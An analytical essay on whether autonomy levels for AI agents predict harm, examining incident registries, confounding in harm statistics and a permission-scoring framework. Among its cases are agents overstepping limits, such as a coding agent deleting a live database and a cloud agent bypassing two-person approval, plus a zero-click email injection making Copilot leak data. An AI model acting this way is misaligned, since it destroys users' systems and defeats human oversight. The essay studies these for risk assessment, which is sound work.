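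Feng and colleagues propose assigning an agent's autonomy level by testing it. The agent first attempts tasks alone, and it is at level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If not, the user becomes more involved in each round until it does. A better model could therefore raise an agent's level even if users supervised it just as before. This seems inconsistent with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability. The test also does not measure harm.

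**A test of whether autonomy levels predict risk needs to measure observed harm and how much the agent is used.** Lassiter and Bent include the rate of human intervention in their safety metrics, but it has the same weakness as disengagement counts for self-driving cars.

**The autonomy level must add information.** A rating could correlate with harm merely because more autonomous agents also tend to have more power or riskier tasks. In the invented example below, supervision makes no difference to either kind of agent.

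| Harmful runs per 100,000 | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that only read | 1 | 1 |
| Agents that change live systems | 20 | 20 |
| All agents | 4.8 | 16.2 |

The last row differs because agents that change live systems account for 20% of the supervised runs and 80% of the unsupervised ones. An analyst who saw only that row would conclude that removing supervision more than triples the risk. If people give agents the most freedom on low-stakes work, as Anthropic's usage data suggest they do, the same comparison can instead understate how much removing supervision adds to the risk.

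No study that meets all four requirements appears to have been published.

### The nearest thing to a test

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 published events involving AI agents and assigns each event one of four autonomy labels. In 336 of the events, a generative AI system took the action itself. Some of these events caused real harm, while in others researchers only showed that harm was possible.

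The share of events with real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This looks close to multiplicative growth mostly because the records include researchers' demonstrations of weaknesses in products, which rarely hurt anybody and make up more of the records at the lower levels. Separating these demonstrations from real attacks and accidents removes most of the trend.

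| Autonomy label | All events with real harm | Attacks and accidents with real harm | Disclosures and demonstrations with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole catalogue as if every level had the same mix of events. The recalculated shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. These figures are unreliable because the whole catalogue contains only three real attacks and accidents involving agents that need approval.

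The recalculation doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either, because it measures the share of published events that involved real harm, not how often agents cause harm. If fully autonomous agents had ten times as many accidents per task, and researchers demonstrated ten times as many of their weaknesses, that share would stay the same.

The study also fails the other requirements. Kumar and colleagues assigned the labels after the events. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choice, so the study gives no measure of agreement. The tools each agent could access are unknown for all 487 records, so nobody could use the records to test whether autonomy helps predict risk once permissions are known.

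### Why a level may forecast poorly

The main reason to doubt that autonomy levels predict risk is that they can leave out what an agent is able to damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an autonomy rating of 3 both to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which can send instructions to other people's computers. The two systems do differ in their efficacy ratings, which are 1 for AlphaGo and 3 for Claude. Feng and colleagues make the same point with an agent that can use only a calculator. It may run all day unsupervised, and so be highly autonomous, but it can do very little.

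An unsupervised agent can therefore be safer than a supervised one. Suppose one agent summarises reports without supervision. It makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 tasks, and each wastes $20 of somebody's time, for a loss of $2,000. Another agent pays invoices, and a person approves every payment. In 10,000 tasks, it proposes 10 wrong payments of $5,000 each. The approver stops six of them, which is about the share of overreaching actions that people blocked in Yan's experiment. The other four cost $20,000, ten times the loss from the unsupervised agent.

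Read access can still be harmful. In 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data, even if nobody clicked anything in it. Kumar and colleagues found no record of harm to customers. They gave the case their lowest autonomy label because the user had started the session and the system was not running a task of its own. An agent that only reads is safe to leave unsupervised if the information it reads cannot leave the system.

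Severe harm can also happen without much autonomy. In one low-autonomy incident in Wang and colleagues' collection, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address to visit. He died while trying to get there. Of the 54 incidents in which people came to depend on an AI in unhealthy ways, 49 were at low autonomy. A chatbot can do this kind of harm just through repeated conversation, so restricting what it can do alone would not prevent the harm.

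Adjacent levels may also differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself (level 5) with one that needs one simple approval first (level 4), and they regard the risks as similar. They add that a user can even make the results worse if the material is too complex for them to follow.

### What levels are good for

These objections apply mostly to comparisons between different agents. Levels are more reliable for comparing two settings of the same agent. If the firm in the invoice example removed its approver, all ten wrong payments would go through, and the loss would rise from $20,000 to $50,000. The level would correctly show which setting was riskier, though not by how much.

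Autonomy levels also indicate how many chances people have to stop an error. All 12 failure types Wang and colleagues identified occurred at both low and high autonomy. These shares, calculated from their counts, show which types differed most between the two.

| Type of failure | Share of 453 low-autonomy incidents | Share of 242 high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did more than the user had asked | 38% | 38% |
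| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| Agent used authority beyond its original purpose | 4% | 12% |
| User could not tell where information came from | 41% | 17% |

Agents overstepped equally often in the two groups, but people were far more likely to run out of time to intervene when autonomy was high. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Some of the difference follows from the definition of high autonomy, which requires people to be absent for part of the work. Wang and colleagues also draw no conclusions from the size of their counts, because public databases contain only reported failures. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if autonomy levels are a better predictor of whether people can catch a mistake than of whether an agent makes one.

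Autonomy levels are useful for assigning duties, even if they predict harm poorly. The SAE levels specify whether a driver must watch the road, which is reason enough to have them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while highly autonomous ones may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. Feng and colleagues suggest testing whether agents at levels 2 and 3 ask for help at the right time, and testing long-term planning most carefully in agents at levels 4 and 5.

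Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and evidence that the agent never acts above a stated autonomy level. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool for changing databases would have to apply again, even if users supervised the agent as before.

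A certificate would show who is supposed to be involved, but it could not ensure that they are. In December 2025, an engineer assigned Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent received the engineer's access rights. Changes to the live system normally needed approval from two people, but those rights let the agent bypass that rule. It decided to delete and rebuild the system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The safeguard failed because of the agent's permissions, which a scale of human involvement does not measure.

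### Scoring permissions and consequences

One alternative is to rate what an agent is allowed to do (its action authority), whether people can undo its actions, and how far the effects could spread. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, does this by scoring agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, one of which is autonomy. For action authority, an agent that can only read or advise gets 1, one that creates or changes content gets 2, and one that can carry out transactions gets 3. For reversibility, 1 means that people can fully undo an action and 3 means that they can't. Other dimensions cover the systems an agent can reach, the number of people a failure would affect, the sensitivity of its data, and the routes by which data can leave.

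The scores place each agent in one of three tiers. An agent goes in Tier 3, the highest, if it has any score of 3 or is at level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues. Any other agent goes in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2, and in Tier 1 if it scores 1 on everything. ARC's designers also average the scores, which they say helps to separate Tiers 1 and 2, but under their rules the average cannot change the result. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already keeps the agent out of Tier 1.

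Using the maximum score suits a cautious regulator, because several harmless features should not cancel out one dangerous feature. It also puts many agents in the top tier. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would be in that tier. The table shows five of the seven example profiles in ARC.

| Agent type | Autonomy level | Total score (12 to 36) | Dimensions scored 3 | Tier |
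|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 14 | None | 2 |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 15 | None | 2 |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 17 | Data sensitivity | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 25 | System reach, data exits | 3 |
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 28 | Autonomy and three others | 3 |

Decision support is in the top tier because it may handle regulated data such as medical records, even though a person makes every final decision. A higher tier therefore doesn't always mean more autonomy. But the transaction agent's place below decision support looks wrong. ARC describes transaction agents as making purchases and payments, yet the example scores 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that can only read or advise. Under ARC's definitions, full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would put the agent in Tier 3.

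ARC also gives conflicting tiers for a coding assistant that only suggests code. Its table of coding assistants lists the expected tier as Tier 1, but the worked example puts such a tool in Tier 2 because it has session memory and may see confidential code. ARC's designers acknowledge that scoring is subjective. They report no test of whether different raters reach the same tier, and they describe the example scores as illustrations, not assessments of real systems.

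The stated purpose of a permission may differ from what the access settings allow. Permissions can therefore be harder to rate than they seem, even though, unlike autonomy, they are written down. The agent that deleted a database in nine seconds used an access token that its owner had obtained for managing web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to destroy live data. An assessor who relied on the token's stated purpose would have scored the agent far too low.

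Reversibility can also change from one command to the next. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, a normally harmless task. The agent deleted an entire section of the user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. To score such an agent correctly, an assessor has to consider the worst command it could run, not just the task it receives.

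Scoring permissions has a stronger rationale than scoring autonomy alone, because an agent can't directly damage a system it can't reach. But its ability to predict harm is just as untested. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ARC's tiers with later harm, and one would be hard to make from public incident records. Kumar and colleagues tried to record each agent's authority, the reversibility of its actions and the money lost, but their sources mentioned these too rarely for analysis.
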